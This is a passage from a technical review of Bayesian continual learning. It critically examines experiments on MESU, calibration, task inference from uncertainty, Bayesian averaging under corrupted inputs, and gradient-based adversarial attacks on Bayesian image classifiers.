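- Bonnet and colleagues tuned online EWC, synaptic intelligence and the unprotected network for accuracy on the first ten tasks only, then ran them on 200.
- The tuned EWC used a decay factor of 0.2. If this multiplies the old Fisher information after each task, as in Schwarz and colleagues' formula, a task four places back keeps 0.16% of its weight. In MESU it keeps about 45%. The test then measures accuracy over five tasks, which matches MESU's window and far exceeds EWC's.
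- The boundary-free version of EWC has the same factor of 0.2, but applies its updates after every image. Its record of which weights matter would then cover only the last few images. A factor close to 1 would be a much fairer comparison.
- No method replays old examples.

Farquhar and Gal's objection to permuted MNIST applies here too. The experiment is good evidence that endless accumulation makes a small network rigid and that gradual forgetting prevents this, but weak evidence that MESU forgets better than a well-tuned online EWC would.

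The article also introduces a measure of rigidity, which divides 1 by the gap between accuracy on the first and last tasks. This can mislead, because a network that learns every task equally badly has no gap and gets a perfect score. The accuracy on each new task is easier to interpret.

### Animal photographs and interleaved tasks

Bonnet and colleagues also tested MESU on photographs. In one domain-incremental experiment, the network sorts animals into five families, such as cats, and each of four tasks introduces a new species from every family. A pretrained image network converts each photograph into 512 numbers, and only a small network on top of it learns.

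After training on three tasks, the MESU network still had 93% accuracy on the first and had 74% on the fourth, which it had not yet been trained on. A network trained with plain gradient descent had 72% and 65%. These figures are averages over 50 random choices of species, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The higher accuracy on the fourth task suggests that preserving old features can also help with new species. But plain gradient descent was the only comparison, so the experiment cannot show whether MESU does better than other penalties.

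The other experiment used a convolutional network trained from scratch, first on CIFAR-10 and then on ten groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100. The test was task-incremental, with a separate head for each task. When the tasks came one after another, MESU had the highest average accuracy and beat both EWC and synaptic intelligence on eight of the 11 tasks.

Bonnet and colleagues then cut each task into as many as 16 parts and cycled through the tasks one part at a time, to imitate a stream in which old situations return. EWC and synaptic intelligence performed much worse because they computed a new penalty after every part. The unprotected network improved because mixing the tasks resembles ordinary training. With 16 parts, MESU still beat it by 2 to 17 points, depending on the task.

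The competing methods were at a disadvantage here too, because Bonnet and colleagues tuned the strengths of both penalties on the unbroken sequence and kept them for the fragmented ones. An engineer who knew that tasks would return in fragments could choose a weaker penalty or compute it less often. The result still shows that these penalties depend heavily on meaningful task boundaries.

MESU needed more adjustment on photographs than its derivation suggests. On permuted MNIST, it used the derived rules without a learning rate. For the CIFAR network, Bonnet and colleagues multiplied the step for the mean by 5 and the step for the standard deviation by 66. They chose the factor of 66 so that the standard deviations would settle before the first task ended. It shortens the time over which $\sigma$ adjusts from 500,000 batches to about 7,600, so the stated memory window no longer describes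 how long the network remembers.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs after long training

A rigid posterior also damages estimates of uncertainty. Bayesian networks usually detect unfamiliar inputs through epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement between networks sampled from the posterior. MESU's tests measure it as

$$\text{epistemic uncertainty}=\mathcal{H}\bigl[\text{average prediction}\bigr]-\text{average of }\mathcal{H}\bigl[\text{each prediction}\bigr],$$

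where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. Suppose one sampled network gives a label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.33. The difference, about 0.37, is epistemic uncertainty. If both networks had said 0.5, the difference would be zero, because they would agree that the label is a toss-up. Bonnet and colleagues call this second kind aleatoric uncertainty, meaning noise in the data themselves.

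As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, all sampled networks converge to the same network, so the differences between their predictions disappear for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

Bonnet and colleagues trained networks on MNIST for 1,000 passes and tested whether uncertainty still separated ordinary digits from unfamiliar images. The article describes the unfamiliar images as permuted digits in the text but as Fashion-MNIST clothing in the figure caption. The score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. MESU's score stayed close to 1, while diagonal FOO-VB, EWC and an unprotected network lost much of their ability to tell the two apart.

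As a control, the researchers also ran MESU with a window of $10^{15}$ batches, which effectively switches off forgetting and changes nothing else in the method. Its results then matched FOO-VB's, and its standard deviations collapsed in the same way. The loss of uncertainty therefore comes from accumulating evidence without limit, not from another difference between the two methods. This control makes the experiment more convincing than the accuracy comparisons.

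However, this setting is extreme. A thousand passes over 60,000 images are counted as 60 million observations, and much of FOO-VB's overconfidence comes from treating the repeated images as new. A method that counted each image once would avoid that part of the overconfidence without forgetting anything.

After the 200 permuted tasks, where every image was new to the learner, FOO-VB, a Bayesian method with no forgetting mechanism, was again the worst at separating the latest digits from clothing images. Even the networks without a posterior did better, and MESU did better than all of them. Bayesian methods therefore did not always give useful uncertainty in this experiment. In a wider network, some weights stayed uncertain even with a long window, which preserved part of the signal.

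The animal experiment used photographs of whales as unfamiliar inputs. MESU's epistemic uncertainty distinguished them from the five families, but the ordinary network's aleatoric uncertainty did not. Both the training method and the type of uncertainty differ in this comparison, so their effects cannot be separated. The tests did not include an ensemble of ordinary networks, which would also provide a measure of disagreement.

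### Forgetting factors, change points and outliers

Engineers have long had to estimate quantities that change over time, such as the position of an aircraft from noisy radar readings. Bayesian filtering is the general name for updating a posterior over a changing quantity as each observation arrives. The simplest way to allow for change is a forgetting factor. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) writes it as

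$$q_t(\theta)\;\propto\;p(y_t\mid x_t,\theta)\;q_{t-1}(\theta)^{\gamma},\qquad 0\le\gamma\le1,$$

where $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the latest input and label. With $\gamma=1$, this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with $\gamma=0$ the learner starts afresh each time. For a Gaussian, the power multiplies the old precision by $\gamma$. If each observation adds a precision of 0.5 and $\gamma=0.99$, the total settles at $0.5/0.01=50$.

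This formula also discounts the original prior, so the variance of a weight that no longer receives evidence grows without limit, from 1 to 2.7 after 100 steps and to about 23,000 after 1,000. Random draws of such a weight would add a lot of noise to predictions. MESU discounts only the evidence from data, so the variance of an unused weight stays at its prior value.

Kurle, Cseke and colleagues combined forgetting with replay in 2020. According to Bonnet and colleagues, this method builds on VCL, gives older likelihoods an exponentially decaying weight, and replays a small coreset at every step. Bonnet and colleagues suggest adding a tiny coreset to MESU as well, for rare but critical examples. That would address the main weakness of the memory window, but MESU would lose the advantage of storing no data.

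A forgetting factor discards evidence at the same rate whether or not anything has changed. A change-point model instead assumes that the process stays fixed for a while and then jumps. After each observation, it compares the hypothesis that the old process continues with the hypothesis that a new one has begun.

Suppose the learner from the example with two means has seen 200 observations averaging −1, with a noise variance of 1. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a change at each step, and a new mean would come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 10. Then observations of +1 begin to arrive. The first is about twice as probable under a new process as under the old one, which is far too little to outweigh odds of 1 in 1,000. After four, the odds that a change happened when they began are 0.4 to 1. The odds rise to 2.3 to 1 after five and 14 to 1 after six.

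If the learner accepts the change after five observations, its new estimate is 0.98. Ordinary updating would have left the estimate at −0.95, and updating with a forgetting factor of 0.99 would have left it at about −0.9. The change-point model adapts much faster because it can drop all the old evidence at once. But the learner then loses the old task, unless it stores that task's posterior and can recognise when the task returns.

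Outliers cause a different problem because, with Gaussian noise, the estimate moves in proportion to the error, however implausible the observation. If an estimate of 0 has a precision of 50 and a faulty sensor gives a reading of 100, the estimate jumps to $100/51\approx1.96$, about 14 standard deviations away.

A robust likelihood limits this effect by giving less weight to observations that are far from the prediction. One rule multiplies the precision of an observation with error $e$ by $1/(1+e^2/c^2)$. With $c=3$, the faulty reading moves the estimate by only 0.0018. An ordinary error of 1 still moves the estimate by 0.018, compared with 0.020 without the rule.

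Used alone, each remedy makes the other problem worse. If the true value did jump to 100, the robust learner would treat every correct reading as an outlier, and its estimate would still be below 2 after 1,000 readings. This is another form of catastrophic remembering. With a change-point model that assumes Gaussian noise, a single faulty reading of 100 is so improbable under the old process that the model immediately infers a change and discards everything it had learned.

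Combining the two solves this in principle, because several consistent readings in a row are good evidence of a change, while one strange reading is not. This is easy to compute for a single number, but in a neural network each possible time of the last change needs its own mean and variance for every weight. A practical method can therefore track only a few possible times at once.

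## Tests of uncertainty and of shifted or noisy inputs

Most of the experiments so far measured only accuracy. This section covers whether a Bayesian continual learner is more uncertain when it is wrong, and how accurate it remains on inputs that differ from its training data.

### Measuring confidence and disagreement

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. The model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

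$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 95% confidence, of which 54 are correct, and 40 with 60% confidence, of which 28 are correct. It is overconfident by 5 points in the first bin and underconfident by 10 in the second, so its ECE is $0.6\times5+0.4\times10=7$ points.

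A low ECE does not make a model useful. A model that gives every digit a probability of 10%, whatever the image, has an ECE of zero on a balanced test set and an accuracy of 10%. ECE is also an average over one test set, so it doesn't measure how the model behaves on other kinds of input.

A Bayesian system can flag individual inputs using epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement between sampled networks. An engineer sets a threshold, such as the level that only 5% of ordinary validation images exceed, and sends anything above it to a person. The threshold fixes the rate of false alarms, but the number of unfamiliar inputs it catches depends on how much the sampled networks disagree about them. The tests of MESU showed that this disagreement can disappear after long training. A threshold chosen after the first task may also be wrong after the tenth, because the posterior has narrowed.

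### Calibration in generalised VCL

Loo and colleagues directly measured the calibration of a continual learner. They trained generalised VCL with FiLM layers on eight image datasets and compared it with HAT (hard attention to the task), a non-Bayesian method that learns which units each task may use. They did five runs, each with the datasets in a different random order. Both methods were given the task identity at test time. The table gives the ECE in per cent.

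| Dataset | Generalised VCL | HAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| MNIST | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Street-view digits | 0.73 | 2.55 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Traffic signs | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Faces | 0.11 | 5.05 |
| Letters in varied fonts | 0.53 | 3.88 |
| Average | 0.32 | 1.69 |

The two methods had almost the same final accuracy, 80.0% and 80.3%, so higher accuracy alone does not explain the Bayesian method's better calibration. Three datasets account for 85% of HAT's total error.

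The absolute ECE values look too small. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, and on a test of that size and difficulty, chance variation alone would usually give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of several tenths of a per cent. A value of 0.01% suggests that the calculation differed from the standard formula. The comparison is still informative if ECE was calculated the same way for both methods.

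The cause of the difference is less clear. The selected settings were $\beta=0.1$, which counts every example ten times, and $\lambda=50$, so the distribution was far from the one Bayes' rule prescribes. The calibration test did not include VCL, online EWC, or the same network predicting with a single setting of the weights. The last comparison would have isolated the effect of averaging. The result is decent evidence that this method is calibrated on familiar tasks, but it doesn't show whether the method is calibrated on unfamiliar ones, because all the test images came from the datasets used in training.

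### Using uncertainty to identify the task

If a network is confident on its own task and uncertain on all others, its uncertainty can show which task an image belongs to. Henning, Cervera and colleagues (2021) based a method on this idea in *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning*. The method learns a separate posterior for each task, instead of the usual approach of recursively updating one posterior for all tasks.

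Storing all those posteriors would take too much memory, so a second network, called a hypernetwork, generates them. It receives a short list of numbers $e_t$ that identifies task $t$ and outputs the means and variances for the main network's weights. Only the hypernetwork can forget, and a penalty discourages this:

$$\beta\sum_{s<t}\bigl\|f(e_s^*,\psi^*)-f(e_s,\psi)\bigr\|^2.$$

Here $f$ is the hypernetwork, $\psi$ is its weights, and stars mark values saved before training on task $t$. The method replays old posteriors instead of old data, and the hypernetwork can be smaller than the main network.

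At test time, the system runs the image through every task's posterior and picks one posterior. It can pick the one whose average prediction has the lowest entropy, or the one whose sampled networks agree most. The second method uses only epistemic uncertainty. If the system picks the wrong task, the answer counts as wrong.

On a toy problem with three two-dimensional tasks, all versions scored almost 100% when given the task. When they had to infer the task by entropy, a version with a single setting of the weights per task scored 45%, one with a Gaussian posterior scored 81%, and one with a more flexible posterior, generated by another network, scored 100%. The Gaussian version scored 90% when it used the agreement rule instead. The single-setting network was often confident far from its training data, without any basis in that data.

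The results on images were less clear. The table shows final accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. Where the method had to infer the task, it used the entropy rule.

| Method | Split-MNIST, task known | Split-MNIST, task inferred | Split CIFAR-10, task known | Split CIFAR-10, task inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCL with separate heads | 96.5 | 58.8 | 61.1 | 16.0 |
| One weight setting per task | 99.7 | 70.9 | 93.8 | 54.8 |
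| Gaussian posterior per task | 99.7 | 71.7 | 95.4 | 61.9 |
| Flexible posterior per task | 99.8 | 71.9 | 92.8 | 52.0 |
| Gaussian, with 100 stored inputs per task | 98.5 | 90.8 | 92.5 | 64.8 |
| Gaussian, judging 100 images together | 99.7 | 99.7 | 95.4 | 92.9 |

On Split-MNIST, the Gaussian posterior was hardly better than a single setting of the weights at recognising tasks. On Split CIFAR-10 it was seven points better, about seven standard errors, so the disagreement between sampled networks carried extra information there. But a single setting of the weights already provided most of the ability to recognise a task. The flexible posterior, which had been perfect on the toy problem, did worst of the three on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

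Henning and colleagues trained a separate Gaussian posterior for each Split-MNIST task, which makes forgetting impossible. Accuracy was still only 68.4% when the task had to be inferred, no better than the hypernetwork's. The weak point is therefore the uncertainty estimates. On more than a quarter of the digits, a network that had never seen that digit was more confident than the one trained on it.

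The two remedies in the table add information from outside the posterior. Judging 100 images together works because it combines weak evidence from each image, but it requires knowing that they all come from the same task. The other remedy uses stored inputs to train each task's model to be uncertain about the other tasks' images, which helped greatly on digits but little on photographs.

Inferring the task also made elastic weight consolidation fail less badly on Split-MNIST. It scored 20.0%, the usual result of complete failure, with one output layer that grew as classes arrived. Its score rose to 47.7% with a separate head for each task and the entropy rule to choose among them.

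Although entropy worked best on these benchmarks, Henning and colleagues recommend measuring disagreement. An ambiguous, badly written digit can have high entropy even on its own task, so the entropy rule may assign it to another task. Benchmark images are mostly clear, so they rarely expose this fault.

### Two claims of robustness

Kandel and Dera describe the variational methods in *Adaptive Robust Continual Learning based on Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation* as robust and trustworthy. The methods carry a mean and a variance through every layer instead of sampling networks, so one pass yields both a prediction and its variance. One version, AdaCLAIR, multiplies the penalty for leaving the old posterior by the inverse of the old variance. In the expanded formula, this factor divides the penalty on the means by the old variance. VCL's penalty already includes that division, so the two penalties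 on the means are the same up to a constant. Another version, MasCLAIR, freezes about 90% of the weights in each layer, those whose variance is below the layer's 90th percentile.

The tests used five tasks each of Split-MNIST and permuted MNIST. They included no noisy images, attacks or measure of calibration, so "robust" here means only that the network retained old tasks. The main accuracy score averages only the current task and the one before it, so by the fifth task a network could have forgotten the first three without affecting the score. A separate forgetting measure covers all the old tasks. On permuted MNIST, forgetting ended at 0.6 points for MasCLAIR and 18 for VCL.

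The summary table also appears to swap the two results for elastic weight consolidation. It lists 86.2% on Split-MNIST and 92.3% on permuted MNIST, but the task-by-task figures average 92.3% and 86.2%, respectively. If so, AdaCLAIR's lead on Split-MNIST shrinks from 6.5 points to 0.4, and its lead on permuted MNIST grows from 1.3 points to 7.4.

Kandel and Dera plotted the average predictive variance after each task. It rose across the Split-MNIST tasks, which they interpret as lower confidence on old tasks, and fell across the permuted MNIST tasks, which they interpret as successful adaptation. They read both trends as favourable, so neither could have counted against the method. A useful test would check whether the variance was higher on the images the network got wrong.

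*Uncertainty Quantification in Vision Based Classification* (Javed, 2022) did add noise. The thesis combines a neural network that extracts features with a Gaussian process, a model that keeps a distribution over functions rather than weights. When the validation loss stops improving, the method multiplies the learning rate for each network weight by a measure of that weight's uncertainty, much as Ebrahimi and colleagues' method does. It multiplies the learning rate for the Gaussian process by the largest predictive variance divided by the mean. That ratio is never below 1, so this second adjustment can only speed up learning and does not protect old tasks.

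Javed compared the method with that of Ebrahimi and colleagues on test images with added Gaussian noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is 0 decibels when the noise and the image have equal power, and −6 decibels when the noise has about four times the image's power. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over tasks.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Split-MNIST, Ebrahimi | Split-MNIST, Javed | Permuted MNIST, Ebrahimi | Permuted MNIST, Javed |
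|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.7 | 95.0 | 87.9 | 81.0 |
| 6 | 99.4 | 95.6 | 83.1 | 47.3 |
| 0 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 63.6 | 26.3 |
| −4 | 93.4 | 95.9 | 43.6 | 18.6 |
| −5 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 37.3 | 14.4 |
| −6 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 31.8 | 13.2 |

Javed concludes that the Gaussian process tolerates heavy noise better on Split-MNIST and worse on permuted MNIST. The evidence for the Split-MNIST claim is weak, because the method's accuracy there is higher at the worst noise level than at the mildest and jumps by more than six points between −5 and −6 decibels. Variation between runs could easily be that large, and the table has no error bars.

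The ranking of the two methods on permuted MNIST depends on the size of the model. The small version averaged 37% across all noise levels, compared with 62% for Ebrahimi and colleagues' method, but a larger version, with 256 input features instead of 128 and a finer grid for the Gaussian process, averaged about 78%. Both methods are Bayesian, and this noise test included no ordinary network, so it can't show whether a posterior helps against noise.

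### Bayesian averaging on corrupted images

The best evidence on that question comes from networks trained on a single task, and it is unfavourable. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied changes to the inputs, such as blur or noise, that leave the correct labels unchanged. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average of a 20-layer network beat the same network trained in the standard way by more than five percentage points. On heavily pixelated images that people can still recognise, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the standard network. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so a crude approximation is unlikely to explain the Bayesian network's lower accuracy.

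The next table gives accuracy in per cent for a small fully connected network trained on MNIST. The ordinary network uses weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Mean-field variational | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
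| Changed scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Changed brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Added stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

The most accurate posterior did worst on five of the six corruptions because the training data left some weights unconstrained. Some pixels near the border are black in every MNIST training image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is multiplied by zero throughout training, so its value doesn't affect the likelihood and its posterior equals its prior. The weight therefore takes a random value in each sampled network. In an ordinary network, weight decay sets the same weight to zero, so the network ignores the pixel.

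Suppose 100 such pixels change from 0 to 1 in a corrupted image, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. The input to a hidden unit then shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$, different in every sampled network. A typical hidden unit outputs zero for any negative input, so if its input was 0 before, its average output rises to about 0.4, and averaging over more networks does not remove this rise. In a linear model, the shifts would average out to zero.

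The same thing happens whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear rule. If two neighbouring pixels are always equally bright, the data determine only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution, and it affects predictions once noise makes the pixels differ. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to MNIST along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least and, separately, along the 50 in which they vary most. Noise in the low-variance directions harmed the Bayesian average but barely affected the ordinary network. The two were similarly robust to noise in the high-variance directions.

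In the earlier example with two means, the exact posterior was too narrow because the model was wrong. Here the posterior is as wide as Bayes' rule requires, but the prior is a poor guess about directions that the data don't constrain. A mean-field posterior is less affected, because it cannot represent two weights whose sum is known but whose difference is uncertain. It still keeps the random weights on pixels that are always black.

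Uncertainty estimates also deteriorated. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Bayesian networks had a lower calibration error than a single ordinary network on average, but a higher one on the most severe impulse noise and pixelation. At high levels of corruption they did much worse than a deep ensemble, which averages ten ordinary networks trained separately.

The Bayesian networks beat a single ordinary network under some shifts, such as a test on photographs from another collection, STL-10. In another test, ten added pixels revealed the label during training but were missing at test time. A convolutional Bayesian network scored 64%, an ordinary one 49% and an ensemble 73%. All these experiments used fairly small networks.

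As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues proposed a Gaussian prior on the first-layer weights with covariance $\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The prior variance is then only $\epsilon$ in directions where the inputs never vary. With a convolutional network on MNIST, this prior raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 33% to 58%. It helped little with fog or changed brightness, which shift the average pixel value, and they proposed a second prior for those. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian average was still less accurate than the ordinary network, even with the covariance-based prior.

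### Inherited priors under shift

Izmailov and colleagues trained each network on one dataset with a fresh prior. A Bayesian continual learner instead takes its prior from earlier tasks, so conclusions about that case are inferences from the mechanism they describe, not experimental results.

An inherited prior should ease the problem when the tasks vary. With a Gaussian posterior and no deliberate forgetting, each task adds precision, so an earlier task may already have determined a weight that the newest task ignores. Permuted MNIST moves the border pixels to different positions in each task. If a tenth of the pixels are always black, only about 1% of input positions are black in both of the first two tasks. In Split-MNIST, the same border pixels are black in all five tasks, so their weights keep the original prior, and the learner should be as vulnerable to noise in those pixels as if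 it had trained on all the digits at once.

The remedy may conflict with continual learning. A prior built from the first task's inputs is very narrow in directions that a later task may need. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, moving a weight by 0.5 in such a direction would add a penalty of $0.5^2/(2\times0.0001)=1{,}250$, which can also cause catastrophic remembering. Recomputing the prior for each task would avoid this, but the learner would no longer be using the old posterior as its prior.

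Gradual forgetting, as in MESU, could bring the problem back. If a weight was constrained only by an old task, it eventually becomes random again in the sampled networks, and a corrupted image can activate it.

Elastic weight consolidation predicts with one setting of the weights, so it does not average predictions over random draws of them. Its safety on shifted or noisy inputs depends on weight decay, which its penalty does not include. Izmailov and colleagues point out that without an explicit pull towards zero, unconstrained weights stay at their initial values, which are usually random.

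## Attacks on Bayesian networks and continual learners

An attacker who knows a network's weights can calculate which small changes to an input are likely to do the most damage. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the input $x$, then moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\tilde x=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L\right).$$

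Suppose a network's score is a sum over 784 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.05. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 0.1 typically shifts the score by 0.14, because most of the changes cancel. FGSM with $\epsilon=0.1$ shifts it by 3.9, because every change moves the score in the same direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is usually stronger. It takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and keeps the total change to any pixel within $\epsilon$.

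Some researchers have attacked Bayesian networks trained on a single task, and others have attacked continual learners, but few studies connect the two. A brief search of preprints found no study comparing attacks on the same continual learner with and without a posterior, so the evidence on whether Bayesian penalties improve robustness is indirect.

### Gradients that cancel on average

Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, prove that in an idealised limit these attacks have no gradient to follow. Realistic images are a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixels, and the proof treats them as a surface, the data manifold, inside the space of inputs. The argument has three steps:

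1. If a network has zero loss everywhere on the surface, its loss does not change along the surface, so any gradient must point away from it.
2. Training data do not determine the slope in those directions. Whatever the slope of one infinitely wide network that fits the data, another fits equally well and has the opposite slope.
3. If the posterior gives opposite slopes equal weight, they cancel in the average.

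For example, if a model outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and $x_2$ is always 0 in the training data, the weight $w_2$ keeps its prior, which is centred on 0. One sampled model may have a slope of 0.5 in the $x_2$ direction and another −0.5, but the average slope is zero.

The third step does not hold for every distribution over weights. A 2020 version of the paper only conjectured it for Bayesian networks. The journal version proves it for Gaussian processes, which Bayesian networks with independent Gaussian priors become as their layers grow infinitely wide. In regression, the average prediction of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum over the training inputs $x_i$:

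$$\bar f(x)=\sum_i c_i\,K(x,x_i).$$

The kernel $K$ measures the similarity of two inputs. If it depends on their dot product, so that $K(x,x_i)=g(x\cdot x_i)$, the slope in a direction $v$ is

$$\sum_i c_i\,g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i).$$

When the data lie on a flat surface through the origin and $v$ is perpendicular to it, every $v\cdot x_i$ is zero, so the slope is also zero. Bortolussi and colleagues extend the proof to other common kernels and to classification.

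The guarantee for a Bayesian network rests on these assumptions:

- The layers are infinitely wide, and the weights have independent Gaussian priors.
- The network averages its predictions over the exact posterior.
- The data lie on a flat surface. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved ones, because nearby training points usually matter most.
- The loss is close to zero everywhere on that surface. Otherwise an attacker can still follow a gradient along it.

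Even then, the theorem covers only attacks that use gradients. A zero slope at the original image also does not guarantee safety a short distance away. If the loss rises as $10t^2$ with distance $t$ from the surface, its slope at the surface is zero, but at $t=0.3$ the loss is 0.9. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so in a finite network a tiny leftover slope may be enough for the attack to work, as Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge.

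The theorem also does not show that a posterior is necessary. In the example with two inputs, an ordinary model trained with weight decay sets $w_2$ to zero and has the same flat slope. More generally, kernel ridge regression, a non-Bayesian method, finds a single function that equals the average prediction of Gaussian process regression.

### Experiments in favour of the theorem

Bortolussi and colleagues first tested the cancellation on artificial data that lie on a line in a plane. With 512 hidden units, the average slope at right angles to the line was 0.123 for an ordinary network and between 0.013 and 0.048, depending on the assumed noise, for networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). The ordinary network's slope was 0.434 with 16 units and shrank as the network got wider, so part of the effect comes from width.

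They then attacked networks with one hidden layer of 512 units, using PGD with $\epsilon=0.1$ on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST. The table gives results from the paper's preprint (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022). Its PGD columns show the percentage of test images on which the attack failed.

| Network | MNIST accuracy | MNIST, PGD failed | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST, PGD failed |
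|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4 | 33.4 | 89.1 | 41.0 |
| Mean-field variational | 97.4 | 50.8 | 86.2 | 58.1 |
| HMC | 91.4 | 86.4 | 82.8 | 63.9 |

The ranking fits the theory, since the best approximation to the posterior resisted the attack best. But it was also the least accurate on normal images. In a larger comparison of more than 1,000 networks, the more accurate HMC networks on MNIST tended to be more robust, while the more accurate ordinary networks tended to be less robust. The Bayesian networks also did better against ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient by querying the network with slightly different inputs.

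### Stronger attacks

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found errors in the code behind several such claims. The code in all the earlier work they re-examined applied the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, twice. Standard attack software applies a softmax itself, but a Bayesian network already outputs averaged probabilities. The second softmax flattens these probabilities, so a network that is certain of its answer among ten classes appears only 23% confident, and the attack becomes weaker.

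Feng and colleagues found two further problems in the code of Carbone, Bortolussi and their co-authors. One was that some raw scores were so large that the computer rounded the gradient to zero. For instance, a gap of 200 between two scores gives the lower-scoring label a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent. The attack then had no usable gradient, so the network looked robust.

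The code also averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' losses. A stronger attack takes the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. Suppose one sampled network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 and a second, already fooled, gives it 0.001. Averaging the gradients puts twice as much weight on the second network as on the first, although attacking the second further gains little. With the stronger attack, the first network gets about 250 times as much weight as the second.

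After correcting these errors, Feng and colleagues attacked the networks again on MNIST with $\epsilon=0.3$. Accuracy under PGD was 2.2% for HMC, compared with the 97.0% originally reported, and 0.07% for the variational network, compared with 93.8%.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed a penalty to make Bayesian networks robust, but their code attacked one randomly sampled network instead of the average. Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that epistemic uncertainty helped to detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs. Their code processed normal and attacked images in separate batches and left part of the network in training mode, so each batch's statistics could reveal whether its images had been attacked. It also corrupted the noisy images used for comparison. With these errors fixed, the detector did no better than chance.

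Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests on four kinds of Bayesian network. They used HMC, mean-field variational inference, function-space variational inference (a single-task relative of S-FSVI) and Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off units at test time and treats the varying predictions as samples from a posterior. The attacker knew the whole model and took 40 PGD steps, with $\epsilon$ at 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The CIFAR-10 column is for a larger network that was too big for HMC.

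| Network | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3 | 0.6 | 6.7 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Mean-field variational | 99.2 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Function-space variational | 99.3 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary | 99.3 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 4.7 |

Every attacked network scored below the 10% expected from random guessing. The Bayesian networks had no advantage over the ordinary one, and Feng and colleagues found no significant difference with smaller values of $\epsilon$ either.

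### Attacks on uncertainty

A network that cannot classify an attacked image might still notice that something is wrong. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of normal and attacked images and let the network reject those it was most uncertain about. They measured accuracy on the remaining images and averaged it over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. A perfect detector scores about 85 on this measure, random rejection scores 50, and a network that rejects all the normal images first scores about 15. (Feng and colleagues give the limits as 87.5 and 12.5, which assumes that accuracy changes in a straight line as the network rejects more images.)

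Their strongest attack uses 40 steps to change the predicted label and then another 40 to lower the network's uncertainty. They also attacked the detection of unfamiliar inputs. They gave networks trained on digits a mix of digit and clothing images, and altered the clothing images to make the networks less uncertain about them. For networks trained on clothing, they altered the digit images instead.

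| Network | Detecting attacks, MNIST | Detecting attacks, Fashion-MNIST | Detecting unfamiliar images, MNIST | Detecting unfamiliar images, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60.2 | 41.3 | 47.2 | 45.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.3 | 28.9 | 20.0 | 21.4 |
| Mean-field variational | 20.3 | 24.9 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Function-space variational | 17.5 | 24.2 | 15.5 | 15.2 |

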